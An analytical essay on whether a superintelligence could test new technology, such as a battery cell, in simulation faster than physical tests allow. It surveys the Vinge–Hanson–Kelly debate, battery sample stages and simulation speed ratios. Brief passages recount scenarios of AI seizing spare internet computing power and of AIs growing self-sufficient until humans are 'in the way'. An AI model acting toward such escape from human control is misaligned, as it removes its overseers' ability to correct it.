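# Could a superintelligence test new technology in simulation faster than reality, or would physical tests still set the pace?

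## What is claimed and what is disputed

A superintelligence is an AI far better than the best people at nearly all mental work. Forecasters usually assume that it would also think much faster than a person, and many conclude that it would develop new technology much faster too. How much faster is disputed, because new technology needs testing, and some tests take a long time. Some forecasters expect a fast AI to run most of its tests in simulation. Their critics answer that someone has to check a simulation against the real world, so building and testing physical things would set the pace.

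Suppose an AI that thinks a thousand times faster than its engineers has designed a new battery cell, and a carmaker wants to know whether the cell will last ten years. The AI finished the design in a weekend, doing more than five years' worth of an engineer's thinking. But the cell ages as side reactions slowly use up the material that stores charge, and the AI's speed doesn't make those reactions run faster. If the AI puts the cell on a test bench and waits, it will have its answer in ten years, during which it could do ten thousand years of thinking. Can it find out sooner?

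The obvious way is to run a simulation, a computation that predicts how a physical system will behave. Here, the program would start from the cell's materials and the way people drive and charge their cars, and calculate how much charge the cell can still hold after each simulated month. If it gets through ten simulated years in about three and a half days, its speed ratio (simulated time divided by the real time the computation takes) is about 1,000. This speed is separate from how fast the AI thinks, so even a very fast-thinking AI may have to wait for a slow calculation, as engineers do now.

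A fast simulation is useful only if its results are accurate. A simulation's fidelity is how closely its results match what the real system does, for the quantity of interest. Fidelity can vary between quantities, so a program could predict the cell's voltage on its first day almost perfectly but predict its capacity in year nine very badly. An emulation is a simulation detailed enough to stand in for the real system in every respect the test depends on. To replace the ten-year bench test entirely, the AI would need an emulation of the cell's ageing, which could omit details that don't affect ageing, such as the colour of the casing.

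The AI could check whether its simulation was accurate through validation, which means comparing the simulation's predictions with measurements of the real system. For example, it could run real cells for six months and compare their loss of capacity with the predicted loss. This is a physical test, meaning a trial of a real object, material or organism. If the numbers agree, the AI has some reason to trust the simulation's predictions for the first six months. It has reason to trust the predictions for the other nine and a half years only if nothing new starts to go wrong in that time, and much of the disagreement is about how often one can count on that.

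### The argument for simulation

The argument that a superintelligence could test new technology faster in simulation goes back at least to Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer who popularised the word "singularity" for the moment when machines overtake human intelligence. In *Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) compared simulation with natural selection. A species can test a thicker coat only if some animals grow one and natural selection acts on them over generations. In Vinge's words, "the world acts as its own simulator". People can imagine what would happen and discard bad ideas before acting on them, which Vinge thought lets them solve many problems thousands of times faster than natural selection could. He expected machines to run such simulations much faster still, making the future as different from the human past as people are from the lower animals.

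He said he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He thought that developments people had expected in a million years, if ever, would probably come in the following century.

The analogy is partly right. At each step, a quicker, safer trial elsewhere replaces a trial in the world, as when a person imagines a branch snapping instead of climbing out on it. But people can imagine outcomes quickly largely because they leave out almost everything, including the stresses in the wood. The picture is good enough because the question is easy and the person has seen branches break before, in real time. In the terms above, people gained speed by accepting low fidelity, and they relied on a lifetime of ordinary experience for validation.

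The battery is a harder case. No engineer can work out a cell's remaining capacity by imagining ten years of side reactions, so the AI needs a far more detailed simulation than any that people run in their heads, and the extra detail takes more computing time. The AI also needs data on how similar cells age. Vinge's analogy makes it plausible that faster simulation would speed up many things, but it does not establish that it would speed up battery testing.

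Vinge considered better minds as well as faster ones. He called a human-like mind on a faster clock "weak superhumanity" and doubted that it was the case worth worrying about. He asked whether a dog's mind, run very fast through a thousand years of dog life, would ever reach a human insight. "Strong superhumanity" would be a better kind of mind. It might find a way to simulate a cell with a tenth of the computation, or devise a one-month measurement to settle a question that would otherwise take ten years. Part of the later dispute is over how much of this ability to expect, which is much harder to quantify than clock speed.

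### Waiting for the results

In 1998 the economist Robin Hanson organised a critical discussion of the singularity because he thought the idea had captured many imaginations but received little scrutiny. According to *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* (Hanson 1998), he invited 34 people to comment, 13 did, and Vinge replied to them. From 6 to 20 September, anybody could join in on the Extropians email list, a forum for people who hoped that technology would free them from human limits.

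The philosopher Max More, one of the thirteen, made the objection that critics still raise. He accepted that human-level AI was possible and that faster thinking would easily follow. But he wrote that a superfast mind of human quality would still have to conduct experiments, wait for the results, and get the cooperation of slower minds. He thought a few such minds would make little difference to the world, and that millions working together would bring impressively swift improvements but no sudden break with the past. Physical changes would take time, in his view, unless advanced nanotechnology and robotics came first.

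In a two-sentence reply to More about the speed of the transition, Vinge referred to the reason he had already given another participant, the philosopher Nick Bostrom, and added that a slow transition would be much safer and that he hoped for one. Bostrom had used the word "Verticality" for a near-vertical rise in technological progress. Vinge had told him that this rise was a plausible side effect of superintelligence, "mostly by analogy" with the past, and had repeated his 1993 sequence of natural selection, then people's internal simulations, then faster machines.

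More said that a fast mind must wait for its experiments, and Vinge replied that machines will simulate faster than brains do. His reply works only if simulation can replace the experiment, and he gave no argument that it can. In the same set of replies, he mentioned battery life as an area of poor technical progress that engineers try to make up for with their large gains in logic hardware. This is some evidence against his analogy between machines and brains, because computers had improved enormously by 1998 and battery designers could use them, yet batteries had still not kept up.

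Hanson (1998) made a broader version of this point in *Singularity*, a post to the list on 7 September. He observed that Vinge seemed only to be rephrasing his old paragraph, which he took to mean that rates of progress rise with the speed of the processors involved, counting the human brain as a processor. Measuring progress by growth in world product, Hanson saw two problems with this claim. Progress had sped up greatly over the hundred thousand years before the twentieth century, although brains had not become any faster. During the twentieth century, the rate of progress hardly changed even as computers became vastly faster. He added that even someone who accepted the link would have to say how strongly progress responds to processor speed before drawing any conclusion about timing.

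The programmer Hal Finney replied the same day, doubting that Vinge meant anything so simple. He argued that machine simulations would be larger, more detailed and more realistic than anything in a human head, as well as faster. He expected a threshold below which crude simulation tools make little difference, and he thought the computers of 1998 were still below it because their total power was too small, compared with that of human brains, to contribute much. He also suspected that economic growth might be the wrong measure, since laboratories could produce ideas far faster than society could absorb them. Hanson answered that growth had long worked this way, with more ideas than anybody could put into practice.

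Neither Hanson nor Finney had a decisive argument. Hanson's figures are evidence against a tight link between processors and growth, but world product includes haircuts, rents and wheat as well as batteries, so a simulation that removed one slow test from one industry would barely affect it. Finney's threshold fits the evidence, but it would have fitted almost any evidence, because every year without a speed-up can count as another year below the threshold. A better argument would have to examine which tests particular technologies need and how long those tests take. The discussion on the list never got that far. On 16 September Hanson gave up trying to focus it, having concluded that Vinge held dramatic opinions about the speed of change but was unwilling to elaborate on them or defend them.

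Hanson invited Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired* magazine, but Kelly was not among the thirteen who wrote. He answered ten years later, in *Thinkism*, a September 2008 post on his blog The Technium. The post criticises a scenario from the Singularity Institute, which worked on creating superintelligence. In the scenario, a smarter-than-human AI absorbs the internet's spare computing power within hours, solves the folding of artificial proteins in a few more hours, and emails rush orders to laboratories that make such molecules. Two days later, after the courier delivery that is the slowest step in the plan, the proteins assemble themselves into a device that can build more advanced nanotechnology.

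Kelly called the belief that intelligence alone can solve problems "thinkism" and thought it confused intelligence with work. He argued that nobody will discover how cells age by reading and thinking about all the existing literature, because it does not contain enough data. In his view, physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider. He also argued that experiments on living things take days, months or years, and that intelligence cannot speed up the metabolism of the cell under study.

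He also anticipated the reply, agreeing that people will one day simulate atoms and cells much faster than real life. But he argued that the "testing, vetting and proving of those models" must also take place in calendar time, to match the rate of the things they model. This argument is better than the one about colliders because it implies a delay even if simulations are fast. The testing he describes is validation, in the sense given above, and the battery needs it too, since a program's prediction for year nine can't be validated until somebody has a nine-year-old battery cell.

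Still, Kelly's "must" is too strong. Somebody may already have a nine-year-old cell, and if the new design resembles older ones, the AI can check its simulation against records that other people spent years collecting. A simulation that passes can then be used for many designs, so the wait comes once per simulator instead of once per battery. Kelly's claim is well supported when a design departs from everything in the records, as radical new technologies do more or less by definition.

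*Think Twice* (2013), a long reply to Kelly, mainly objects that the number of experiments needed is not fixed. It argues that a higher intelligence might learn from ten experiments what a lesser one would learn from a thousand, and could also run its experiments faster, more efficiently or many at a time. It supports this claim with inventions that seem to have come late. The ancient Greeks and Romans had what they needed to make a hot-air balloon, yet nobody is known to have flown one until 1783. Lenses existed for more than two thousand years before anybody saw a cell through one. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who warn that superintelligence would cause human extinction, have since also replied to Kelly's point about experiments.

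These are good examples of people failing to think of things, but they are weaker evidence about testing. A clever Roman might have had the idea for the balloon, and he could then have lit the fire and found out within the hour whether it flew. With the battery, testing takes longer than having the idea. The Second World War is a more relevant example. Radar, jet aircraft, ballistic missiles and nuclear weapons all arrived within about six years, under the same physical limits on experiment as in peacetime. More money, more researchers and harder work evidently made development much faster. *Think Twice* puts the gain at three to four times, by a rough and admittedly subjective estimate. That is large by historical standards but very small next to the factors of a thousand or a million that people mention when discussing fast minds.

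### The forecast now at issue

The dispute now concerns a timescale of a few years. *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (Denain and Ho, Epoch AI, 2026) quotes the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra, who expects a vast population of superhuman AI agents to invent things radically faster than people could. "A year or two into this process", she writes, they will probably have "truly sci-fi technologies like near-light-speed spacecraft or molecular nanotechnology". Molecular nanotechnology means machinery that builds things molecule by molecule.

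Cotra (2026), in *Self-sufficient AI*, considers it plausible that a population of AIs able to survive and grow without humans could exist within five to ten years. She sets out the steps leading to this on her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence. She expects that within a couple of years AIs will be barely able to keep AI research going without people. A couple of years after that, AI companies would lose more by removing the AIs than by removing the people, and within another year the people would only be in the way. These AIs would learn new skills from orders of magnitude less data than today's systems need, including mining, electrical engineering, chip manufacturing and controlling robots. In her account, the main remaining task would be to deploy AI in enough places and build enough machines for it to operate.

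Simulation does not come up in the forecast that Denain and Ho quote, but the AIs would still need to find out things like whether a spacecraft's parts can survive collisions with dust near the speed of light. If development takes a year or two, then either the AIs can calculate such answers, or they need very few physical tests, or the tests are quick. Cotra's point about learning from less data bears on the second possibility, though it seems more convincing for skills than for slow failures. A robot might learn to weld from ten examples instead of the ten thousand it needs now, but even one example of a ten-year-old cell takes ten years to make.

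Denain and Ho, giving their own views in a newsletter of the research group Epoch AI, divide the argument behind the forecast into two claims. The first, which they find quite plausible, is that automating AI research would quickly produce AIs far beyond human experts. The second is that enough of these AIs could then build the science-fiction technologies in a couple of years, which would mean that such technologies are held back mainly by a shortage of very good workers. They do not know whether that is true, and they complain that researchers have thought hard about how capable the AIs might be but hardly at all about how difficult a particular technology is to develop. They also think that growth in GDP, Hanson's yardstick in 1998, may be a poor guide to when any one technology arrives.

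Denain and Ho propose choosing one technology, defining it concretely, stating what the AIs can do, and estimating how long the work would take. They defend this method with cases in which calculation ran far ahead of practice, though they admit that they selected their examples to make the point. In 1903, 41 years before the first rocket reached space, Konstantin Tsiolkovsky calculated that rockets burning liquid fuel could reach the speeds needed for space travel and that gunpowder rockets could not. His case gives some support to both sides. He got the answer about fuels right without a rocket to test, but it still took other people four decades to get one into space. We can't tell from the dates alone how much of that time was spent on tests and how much was lost to a lack of money or interest.

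The dispute over testing is often confused with a separate one over manufacturing. The journalist Timothy B. Lee, debating Cotra in Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, expects it to take ten to twenty years to get from a first working humanoid robot to a hundred million or a billion of them, because factories take time to build and regulators take time to approve things. He could be right even if every test of the robot ran perfectly in simulation, since a forecast that a technology will exist is little help in predicting when it will be common.

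Cotra agreed with her interviewer at 80,000 Hours, a career advice organization, that much of the disagreement about everything else to do with AI comes from different views on how far it will speed up science, technology and manufacturing. The interview describes a thousandfold gap between people's expectations for economic growth.

### Three assumptions

The two sides disagree about three quantities. The battery example shows how each one works, using invented numbers. Suppose the cell needs two years of an engineer's thinking and then ten years of bench tests. An AI that thinks a thousand times faster cuts the thinking to about eighteen hours. Without simulation, the carmaker gets its answer in just over ten years instead of twelve, saving about a sixth of the time.

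If the AI simulates the battery's ageing, the first dispute is over how fast the simulation runs. The relevant comparison is with the real battery, whereas Vinge compared machines with brains when he assumed they would run what-ifs faster. If the simulation runs 1,000 times faster than the battery ages, ten simulated years take less than four days, but at a ratio of 1 they take ten years, which is no faster than a bench test. The ratio depends on how much detail is needed to simulate the ageing, not directly on how fast the AI thinks.

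The second dispute is about how accurate simulations can be. Those who expect rapid progress assume that a simulation can be accurate enough to show whether a design works. Eric Drexler's "design-ahead", the practice of designing machines in detail before anybody has the tools to build them, depends on the same assumption. Sceptics such as Kelly think that this accuracy requires measurements nobody has made yet. Both can be right about different technologies. The accuracy needed also depends on the design's safety margin. If a device has to last ten years and the program predicts eighteen, the device will still last long enough even if the prediction is five years too high. If the program predicts ten and a half, an error of that size means the simulation can't show whether the device will last long enough.

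The last is the number of physical tests that simulation can't replace, and how many of them must be done in sequence. Suppose the carmaker trusts the simulation for nine of the ten years but insists on one year of testing with real cells. At a speed ratio of 1,000, the nine simulated years take a little over three days, so the answer comes after a year and a few days. A computer a thousand times faster still would cut the three days to about five minutes, but the physical test would still take a year.

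## Defining the technology and listing its tests

None of these three quantities has a value for technology in general. Denain and Ho observe that a nuclear weapon is probably much harder to develop than an axe, whoever does the work. How fast a superintelligence would develop a technology therefore depends on which technology it is.

Denain and Ho, in the Epoch AI newsletter of July 2026, avoid this by starting with one technology, then stating what the AIs can do and estimating the time or resources they would need. Their example is a self-replicating interstellar probe, which they define as a machine that can land in a new star system, build copies of itself from local materials and launch them onward at a large fraction of the speed of light. The assumptions about the AIs include how many there are, how fast they run and what machinery they control. For instance, one might assume that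 each AI can do any remote worker's job and needs one H100, a data-centre chip, to run.

The answer can depend heavily on how the technology is defined. "A new battery" might mean a chemistry that works in a coin-sized laboratory cell, or a cell that a carmaker can buy in bulk and put under warranty. In *The A-Sample* (2022), the battery developer SES AI estimates that it takes more than five years to reach the coin-sized cell and often more than ten in total to reach mass production. From here on, the cell in the example has a new chemistry, goes into an ordinary family car and has to last ten years. The AI still thinks a thousand times faster than its engineers, and it can order work from laboratories where people and robots work at their usual speed.

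In response to the objection that people have already done this work, Denain and Ho say they know of only one public example, Damon Binder's study of energy production in an economy with plentiful robot labour. Binder designed a minimal solar power system and found that it could double in size on a scale of weeks, though this estimate concerns manufacturing, not testing. Denain and Ho also respond to people who think the future is too uncertain for such estimates. They point to past successes, including Arthur C. Clarke's proposal to relay signals around the world through three satellites, which they put about 19 years ahead of its time.

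The last objection is that nobody can model a superintelligence. Denain and Ho answer that we can reason from weaker AIs instead. If a billion AIs as good as the top human experts could build molecular nanotechnology within a few years, then a billion smarter ones could too. But smarter AIs might succeed where the expert-level ones would fail, so this argument can't show what a superintelligence would be unable to do. Some of the time that physical tests take doesn't depend on how intelligent the AI is, so a list of the necessary tests is a sensible place to begin the estimate, even for an AI that nobody can model.

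### What the tests are for

*Large Format Cell Testing for Electric Mobility Applications*, an article in the engineering trade magazine *In Compliance*, sorts cell tests into seven groups, mostly by what testers do to the cell, such as measuring, storing, cycling or crushing it. Sorting the tests by what testers want to find out is more useful for judging whether a simulation could replace them.

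Sometimes they want a number that nobody has, such as how well a new electrolyte conducts in the cold. The electrolyte is the material that carries charged atoms between the cell's two electrodes. A simulation of the whole cell can't replace the conductivity measurement, because it needs that number as an input. Another simulation would have to calculate it from more basic physics, probably by following the electrolyte's atoms. Capgemini's *Accelerating Battery Cell Development* (2024), a guide that the consultancy wrote with German battery researchers, notes that early cell simulations can be highly inaccurate because so little data exists on the specific materials.

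Testers also measure cells to check a model. In the process Capgemini describes, engineers test their first full-size prototypes and use the results to correct and validate their earlier simulations. A simulation can't correct or validate itself. A more detailed simulation can check a cruder one, which is often worth doing, but someone must first have checked the detailed one.

Tests also reveal failures that nobody foresaw. In Compliance tells developers to expect such failures, with causes ranging from interactions between parts to variation in suppliers' materials, and considers a failure that engineers understand more valuable than a series of passes. A simulation can reveal an unforeseen failure only if it includes the cause, even though nobody knew to put it there. A program that calculates only the three ageing reactions its programmers knew about will not reveal a fourth. A program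 that starts from the behaviour of atoms might, but it would need much more computing power and would still miss a fault caused by factory dust unless someone included the dust in the simulation. Tests that find unforeseen failures are probably the hardest kind to replace. A superintelligence would foresee more failures than engineers do, so fewer would surprise it, but it could not be sure how many remained.

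Ageing is a different problem because it is expected. Testers store cells at several temperatures and levels of charge to measure how they age on the shelf, called calendar ageing, and repeatedly charge and discharge other cells to measure cycle life. A simulation would have to supply the rates of the reactions involved, including any that start late, and get through the ten years sooner than the cell does. If it can do both, it saves more time on ageing than on any other test.

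Finally, some tests exist to satisfy a regulator or a buyer. Once a cell is past the research-prototype stage, its developer needs to pass UN 38.3, the United Nations' tests for transporting lithium batteries, and some later design changes require retesting. A simulation can replace such tests only if the regulator or buyer accepts its results, so even a perfect one saves no time if the rules require real cells. Unlike the rate of a side reaction, however, those rules can change once people trust the simulation.

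One test often does several of these jobs. Cycling the cells for six months gives the engineers a rate of ageing, checks their simulation, may reveal an unexpected leak, and reassures the carmaker. If the simulation takes over only the first job, the engineers still have to cycle the cells for the other three.

### Fields where the test is a computation

A proof consists of symbols, so a computer can check it directly, without a model that might be inaccurate. The check runs as fast as the computer does.

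The Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about a function that governs how the prime numbers are distributed, shows how fast that can be. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof he had found with the company's AI, Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. The mathematician Andrew Sutherland ran several checking programs on it the same day. The fastest accepted the whole proof in 3 minutes and 15 seconds on 64 processor threads, and another took just under 28 minutes on 80 (Sutherland, 2026, *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*). A day after the release, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof as correct.

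The certification did need people for one part, because a checker can establish that a proof proves a given formal statement, but not that the statement means what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis. Experts in Lean and number theory had vetted the wording, which was part of Mathlib, a shared library of formal mathematics. Software has the same weakness, since a program can pass all its tests and still do the wrong thing if the tests are wrong. Neither problem involves waiting for anything to grow, react or wear out.

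With checking this quick, progress has been rapid. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder (2026) wrote in early December that AIs, or people with heavy help from them, had solved dozens of open problems in the last few months. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI posed about 4,000 open problems to a model and released results on 372 of them, each of which took about three hours of computing on average. The model produced nothing publishable on roughly nine in ten problems, but this hardly mattered because failed attempts use few resources.

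A battery developer with the same success rate would have to make and cycle nine bad cells for every good one. The developer could test all ten at once, so the bad ones need not add time, but each round would still take months, and the next would have to wait for its results. The record in mathematics is good evidence that a shortage of thinking was holding the field back. It suggests that AIs will also get quickly through any part of engineering that people can turn into a calculation with a reliable answer. Determining how much of battery development fits that description requires evidence about batteries themselves.

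Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) makes a similar distinction. The company's AI system AlphaEvolve generates programs, scores them and creates new ones from the best, all without supervision. When it searches for a new catalyst, though, its top-scoring candidates are only leads until someone makes and measures them. Robots can take over some of that work, but the company concedes that automation "cannot rush nature's clock", because cells still take time to grow and reactions take time to finish.

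A survey of 637 scientists by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT suggests that the bottleneck in research is moving toward the laboratory, though most of the scientists don't yet place it there. Hall, in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, reports that about 44% said their main bottleneck had moved over the past two years toward later stages of research, such as experiments and data collection, and 41% had a growing backlog of untested hypotheses. Gamble (2026) interviewed the survey's co-leader, Mihai Codreanu, for *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science*, and reports that nearly a quarter of the scientists named physical experiments or data collection as their constraint, and closer to a third in the physical sciences and engineering. The survey drew on online panels, which may have attracted heavy users of AI.

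### The stages of a new battery cell

Developers take a new cell through a series of samples, each larger or closer to mass production than the one before. The A-sample is the first cell in its final commercial format. The B-sample goes into modules and packs, the assemblies of cells that power a car. The C- and D-samples come from pilot or near-final production lines and go into test vehicles. Few durations are published, and those below are estimates by people in the industry, not records of particular projects.

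| Stage | What it depends on | Duration, SES AI | Duration, Capgemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research: screening materials, synthesising them, assembling coin-sized cells | A candidate material or structure | 5 years or more | No separate figure |
| Small multi-layer cells: first rigorous tests of performance, storage and safety | A chemistry that works in the laboratory | 1–3 years | 1–3 years |
| A-sample: full-size cells | Results from the small cells | 1–2 years | 6–12 months |
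| B-sample: modules and packs | A-sample results and a settled cell design | 1–2 years | 6–12 months |
| C- and D-samples: pilot production and vehicle trials | B-sample results and a working production process | 1–2 years for both | 6–12 months each |

The ageing and abuse tests take place during these stages. The ten-year bench test in the earlier example was a simplification, because carmakers don't wait ten years. As a general guideline, In Compliance recommends six to nine months of storage and cycling data, which engineers use to predict the rest of the cell's life with a model. The industry therefore already relies on simulation for most of the ten years, and researchers are trying to predict battery life from even shorter tests. Abuse tests include overheating a cell, short-circuiting it and driving a nail through it, and most give a result soon afterwards. The transport certificate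 takes one to three months, depending partly on how busy the laboratory is. In Compliance puts the whole sequence from A-sample to the start of production at nearly three and a half years.

Many of these tests can run at the same time, with one group of cells in storage while another is cycled and a third is pierced with a nail. Developers usually make up to 500 A-samples and 10,000 to 20,000 B-samples, according to Capgemini, so they have enough cells to do this. The stages are harder to run in parallel. Each is a build-test cycle, one round of making a prototype, testing it and learning what to change. Engineers can start designing the B-sample while the last A-sample tests are running, but they need the results to finish it. Although the list of tests is long, its serial depth, the number of steps that must happen one after another however many workers or computers are available, is only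 about five if nothing goes wrong. A serious failure in the B-sample can send the developer back to an earlier stage, which adds steps.

Much of the early search for new designs already happens in simulation. General Motors simulated 300,000 battery designs before it built a single cell (Lichtenberg, 2026, *GM simulated 300,000 EV battery designs*). The work used 34,000 years of computer time, or about six weeks per design, so the company had to run a great many calculations at once. A search on that scale would be infeasible with real cells, but GM still has to build and test the cells it chose.

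New chemistries may also take longer than the typical figures suggest. QuantumScape is developing a solid-state cell, which replaces the usual liquid electrolyte with a solid one. The investors' newsletter post *QS* dates its early A-samples to 2022, and *Advanced solid-state lithium-metal sample cells begin shipping* (Froese, 2025) reports that the company began shipping a version of its B-sample in the third quarter of 2025. It was therefore still in the B stage at least two and a half years after those A-samples, which is slower than Capgemini's figures for the two stages together but within the range that SES AI gives. The dates don't show how much of that time was spent waiting for tests and how much learning to manufacture the cell. Other developers have also had trouble with their schedules. *Solid-State Production Timelines* (Hawkins, 2026) compares the years for which five closely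 watched programmes, including Toyota's, have promised customers solid-state cells, and finds that the dates keep changing.

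## Whether the simulation runs faster than the thing it simulates

Battery developers already use a model in place of most of the ten-year life test. Whether a superintelligence could simulate the rest depends first on how fast the simulation runs compared with how fast the battery ages.

Most simulations divide time into short steps. The program calculates how the system changes over one step, then starts the next step from the result. Its speed ratio is therefore:

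speed ratio = simulated time that one step covers ÷ computing time that one step takes

The physics mostly sets the length of a time step, which has to be shorter than the fastest change the simulation must capture. The hardware and the algorithm set the computing time, which better engineering can directly reduce.

### Robots, the climate and computer chips

Rigid-body simulators, which treat a robot as stiff parts connected by joints, run faster than reality on an ordinary workstation. In *BiGym 2.0* (2026), a benchmark of household chores, a simulation of one humanoid robot runs 7 to 11 times faster than real time, using time steps of a thousandth of a second. Rendering the view from the robot's three cameras lowers this to 4 to 6 times.

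Much larger figures are common, but they usually add up many robots. *GPUSimBench* (Zhang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) compared seven simulators on one consumer graphics card. The fastest with robot arms, Genesis, ran 131,072 of them at once and calculated 11.1 million steps a second in total. Each step covered a hundredth of a second, so the card produced about 31 hours of arm movement every second. Yet each arm moved through only 0.85 seconds of that, slightly slower than a real one. A hundred thousand short attempts at picking up a cup would therefore be finished almost at once, but simulating ten years in the life of a single arm would take nearly twelve years at that setting, though the arm would probably run faster if it had the card to itself.

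Robot training mostly needs short attempts. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (Abuelsamen, 2026) surveyed 113 methods for controlling robot hands and found that 54 train by trial and error in simulators that run thousands of copies in parallel.

Climate models also run faster than reality, although they cover a whole planet. In *Computing the Full Earth System at 1 km Resolution*, Klocke, Frauen and colleagues (2025) simulated the atmosphere, oceans, land and carbon cycle on a 1.25 km grid. Using most of one of the world's largest supercomputers, they ran the model 145.7 times as fast as reality, a ratio they call "temporal compression". At that speed, a simulated decade takes 25 days.

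Halving the grid spacing of an atmosphere model cuts its speed to an eighth on the same computer, because it has to calculate four times as many columns of air in steps half as long. An earlier model, SCREAM, had reached 458 times real time on a 3.25 km grid, but by this rule Klocke and colleagues estimate that it would have reached only 26 times real time on their finer grid. A coarser grid speeds up the simulation until there is too little work to keep all the processors busy. On a 10 km grid, the gains from extra graphics processors start to shrink at about 800 times real time, and the practical limit is about 3,200 times, on a 40 km grid. Long production runs also tend to get only part of a machine. According to *EAMxx Decadal Run*, from the American climate-modelling project E3SM, a ten-year run of SCREAM on a fifth of the Frontier supercomputer averaged 0.34 simulated years per day,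 or about 124 times real time.

Chips are much harder to simulate faster than real time. Before a chip goes into production, engineers simulate its logic one clock cycle at a time, and for large designs *GSIM* (2025) puts the usual speed at only a few thousand cycles per second. A finished chip might run at a billion cycles per second, so the simulation runs at a few millionths of its speed. Starting an operating system may take 700 million cycles, according to *CCSS* (2025), which is 0.7 seconds on the real chip and 2.7 days on a simulator running at 3,000 cycles per second. *Stop Paying by the Letter* (2026) finds that printing one short diagnostic message can take more than seven minutes of processor time in a simulation of a full chip.

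Engineers can speed up the simulation of a chip by loading its design onto reprogrammable hardware. They call this hardware emulation, a narrower sense of "emulation" than the one used in this discussion of batteries. *Emulation-based System-on-Chip Security Verification* (2026) reports speeds on the order of a million cycles per second for large designs. At that speed, the operating system starts in about twelve minutes, still a thousand times slower than on the real chip.

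A simulation that runs much slower than the real object can still save time if the object is slow to build and quick to test. Chip designers use such simulations because manufacturing a test chip takes months. In battery ageing studies, the test itself takes most of the time, so a simulation has to run faster than the cell ages to save time.

### One second of molecular motion

A program has to follow atoms to work out from basic physics how fast side reactions use up the cell's materials. *The Anton 3 ASIC* (Adams, Batson and colleagues, 2021) summarises the standard method, molecular dynamics. The program treats each atom as a point, calculates the force on it from the positions of the others, updates its velocity and position by Newton's laws, and repeats. Each step covers only a few femtoseconds (millionths of a billionth of a second), because atoms vibrate so quickly that a much longer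 step would miss the vibrations.

The best-known machine for this work is Anton 3, a supercomputer that D. E. Shaw Research designed specifically for molecular dynamics. The full 512-chip version simulates 100 microseconds per day for a million atoms (Shaw and Moraes, *Anton 3*, 2021), which is about a billionth of the speed of the real process. Anton 3 is still in demand. The Pittsburgh Supercomputing Center announced a 64-chip version for outside researchers from April 2025 (*National Anton Resource for Biomolecular Simulation*), and a committee was still judging applications to use it (National Academies, *Proposal Evaluation for Allocation of Supercomputing Time*, 2026).

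A newer kind of hardware is about as fast as Anton 3. In *Breaking the mold*, Perez, Thompson and colleagues (2024) simulated 200,000 tantalum atoms on a Cerebras processor, a single chip about 21 centimetres across. They reached 1.144 million steps per second, or about 100 microseconds of simulated time per day. Frontier, a far larger general-purpose machine, simulated less than 0.3 microseconds per day on the same kind of problem.

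| What the computer simulates | One step covers | One step takes | Speed ratio | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One humanoid robot | 0.001 seconds | About 0.0001 seconds | 7–11 | *BiGym 2.0* |
| The climate, on a 10 km grid | 75 seconds of weather | About 0.1 seconds | About 800 | Klocke and colleagues |
| A large chip, in software | One clock cycle, or a billionth of a second at 1 GHz | About 0.0003 seconds | About 3 millionths | *GSIM* |
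| A million atoms | About 2 femtoseconds | About 2 microseconds | About 1 billionth | Shaw and Moraes |

The climate model takes about 50,000 times longer to compute each step than Anton 3 does. It still runs faster than real weather because each step covers more than a minute of simulated time.

A molecular simulation that advances two femtoseconds per step needs 5 × 10¹⁴ steps to cover one second of motion, and each step depends on the result of the one before. At a microsecond of computing per step, that takes about 16 years. Simulating ten years of a battery's life at the same rate would take five billion years. Even then, a million-atom simulation would cover only a piece of the battery about 20 nanometres across.

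A superintelligence would presumably design faster computers. Perez and colleagues report that the fastest molecular dynamics simulations went from one step every 40 seconds in 1964 to 1.144 million steps per second in their own work, a gain of about 46 million times in sixty years. Another gain of that size would bring these simulations to about a tenth of real-time speed. But the early progress came largely from rising processor speeds, which levelled off in the mid-2000s, and general-purpose machines have hardly improved in steps per second since 2010.

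Communication between chips also limits the simulation's speed. Simulated atoms on one chip exert forces on those on the next, so the chips have to exchange data at every step. Shim, Greskamp and colleagues (2022), in *The Specialized High-Performance Network on Anton 3*, measured a minimum delay of about 55 nanoseconds between neighbouring chips. Even if the arithmetic took no time and each step needed only one such exchange, the ratio of simulated time to real time would be under 40 billionths.

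A single chip avoids that delay, but to keep up with reality it would have to finish a step every two femtoseconds. Light travels 0.6 micrometres in that time, less than the length of a typical bacterium, and a transistor takes hundreds of times longer to switch once. Faster hardware therefore seems very unlikely to bring this method up to real time. A machine a thousand times faster than today's would take about six days to simulate one second of motion, and five million years to simulate ten years of the battery.

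### Why more computers do not shorten one run

An AI with a million computers can't give each of them a different microsecond of the same simulation, because each microsecond starts from the atoms' positions at the end of the previous one. It can only divide up the work within each step. *ParSplice* (Swinburne, 2024) distinguishes weak scaling, where twice as many processors solve a problem twice as large in the same time, from strong scaling, where they solve the same problem in half the time. Molecular dynamics has excellent weak scaling but poor strong scaling. The Frontier supercomputer, for example, can model trillions of atoms, but only for a very short simulated time.

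Dividing a step among processors works well until each has very little to do. *Scaling Molecular Dynamics with ab initio Accuracy to 149 Nanoseconds per Day* (2024) describes a simulation of 540,000 copper atoms on up to 12,000 computers. With all 12,000 in use, there was less than one atom per processor core, and the program ran at about 62% efficiency. More computers would have raised the speed a little but left more cores idle.

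Running many separate simulations side by side is much easier than speeding up a single one. *Redesigning GROMACS Halo Exchange* (2025), on a widely used molecular dynamics program, describes this as routine but calls a faster rate of steps critical for getting an answer sooner. With a million computers, the AI could simulate a million candidate electrolytes for a microsecond each in the time one computer takes to simulate one, but it could not simulate a single electrolyte for a full second in that time. General Motors ran separate simulations of this kind to search 300,000 battery designs, and an AI with more computers could search far more widely.

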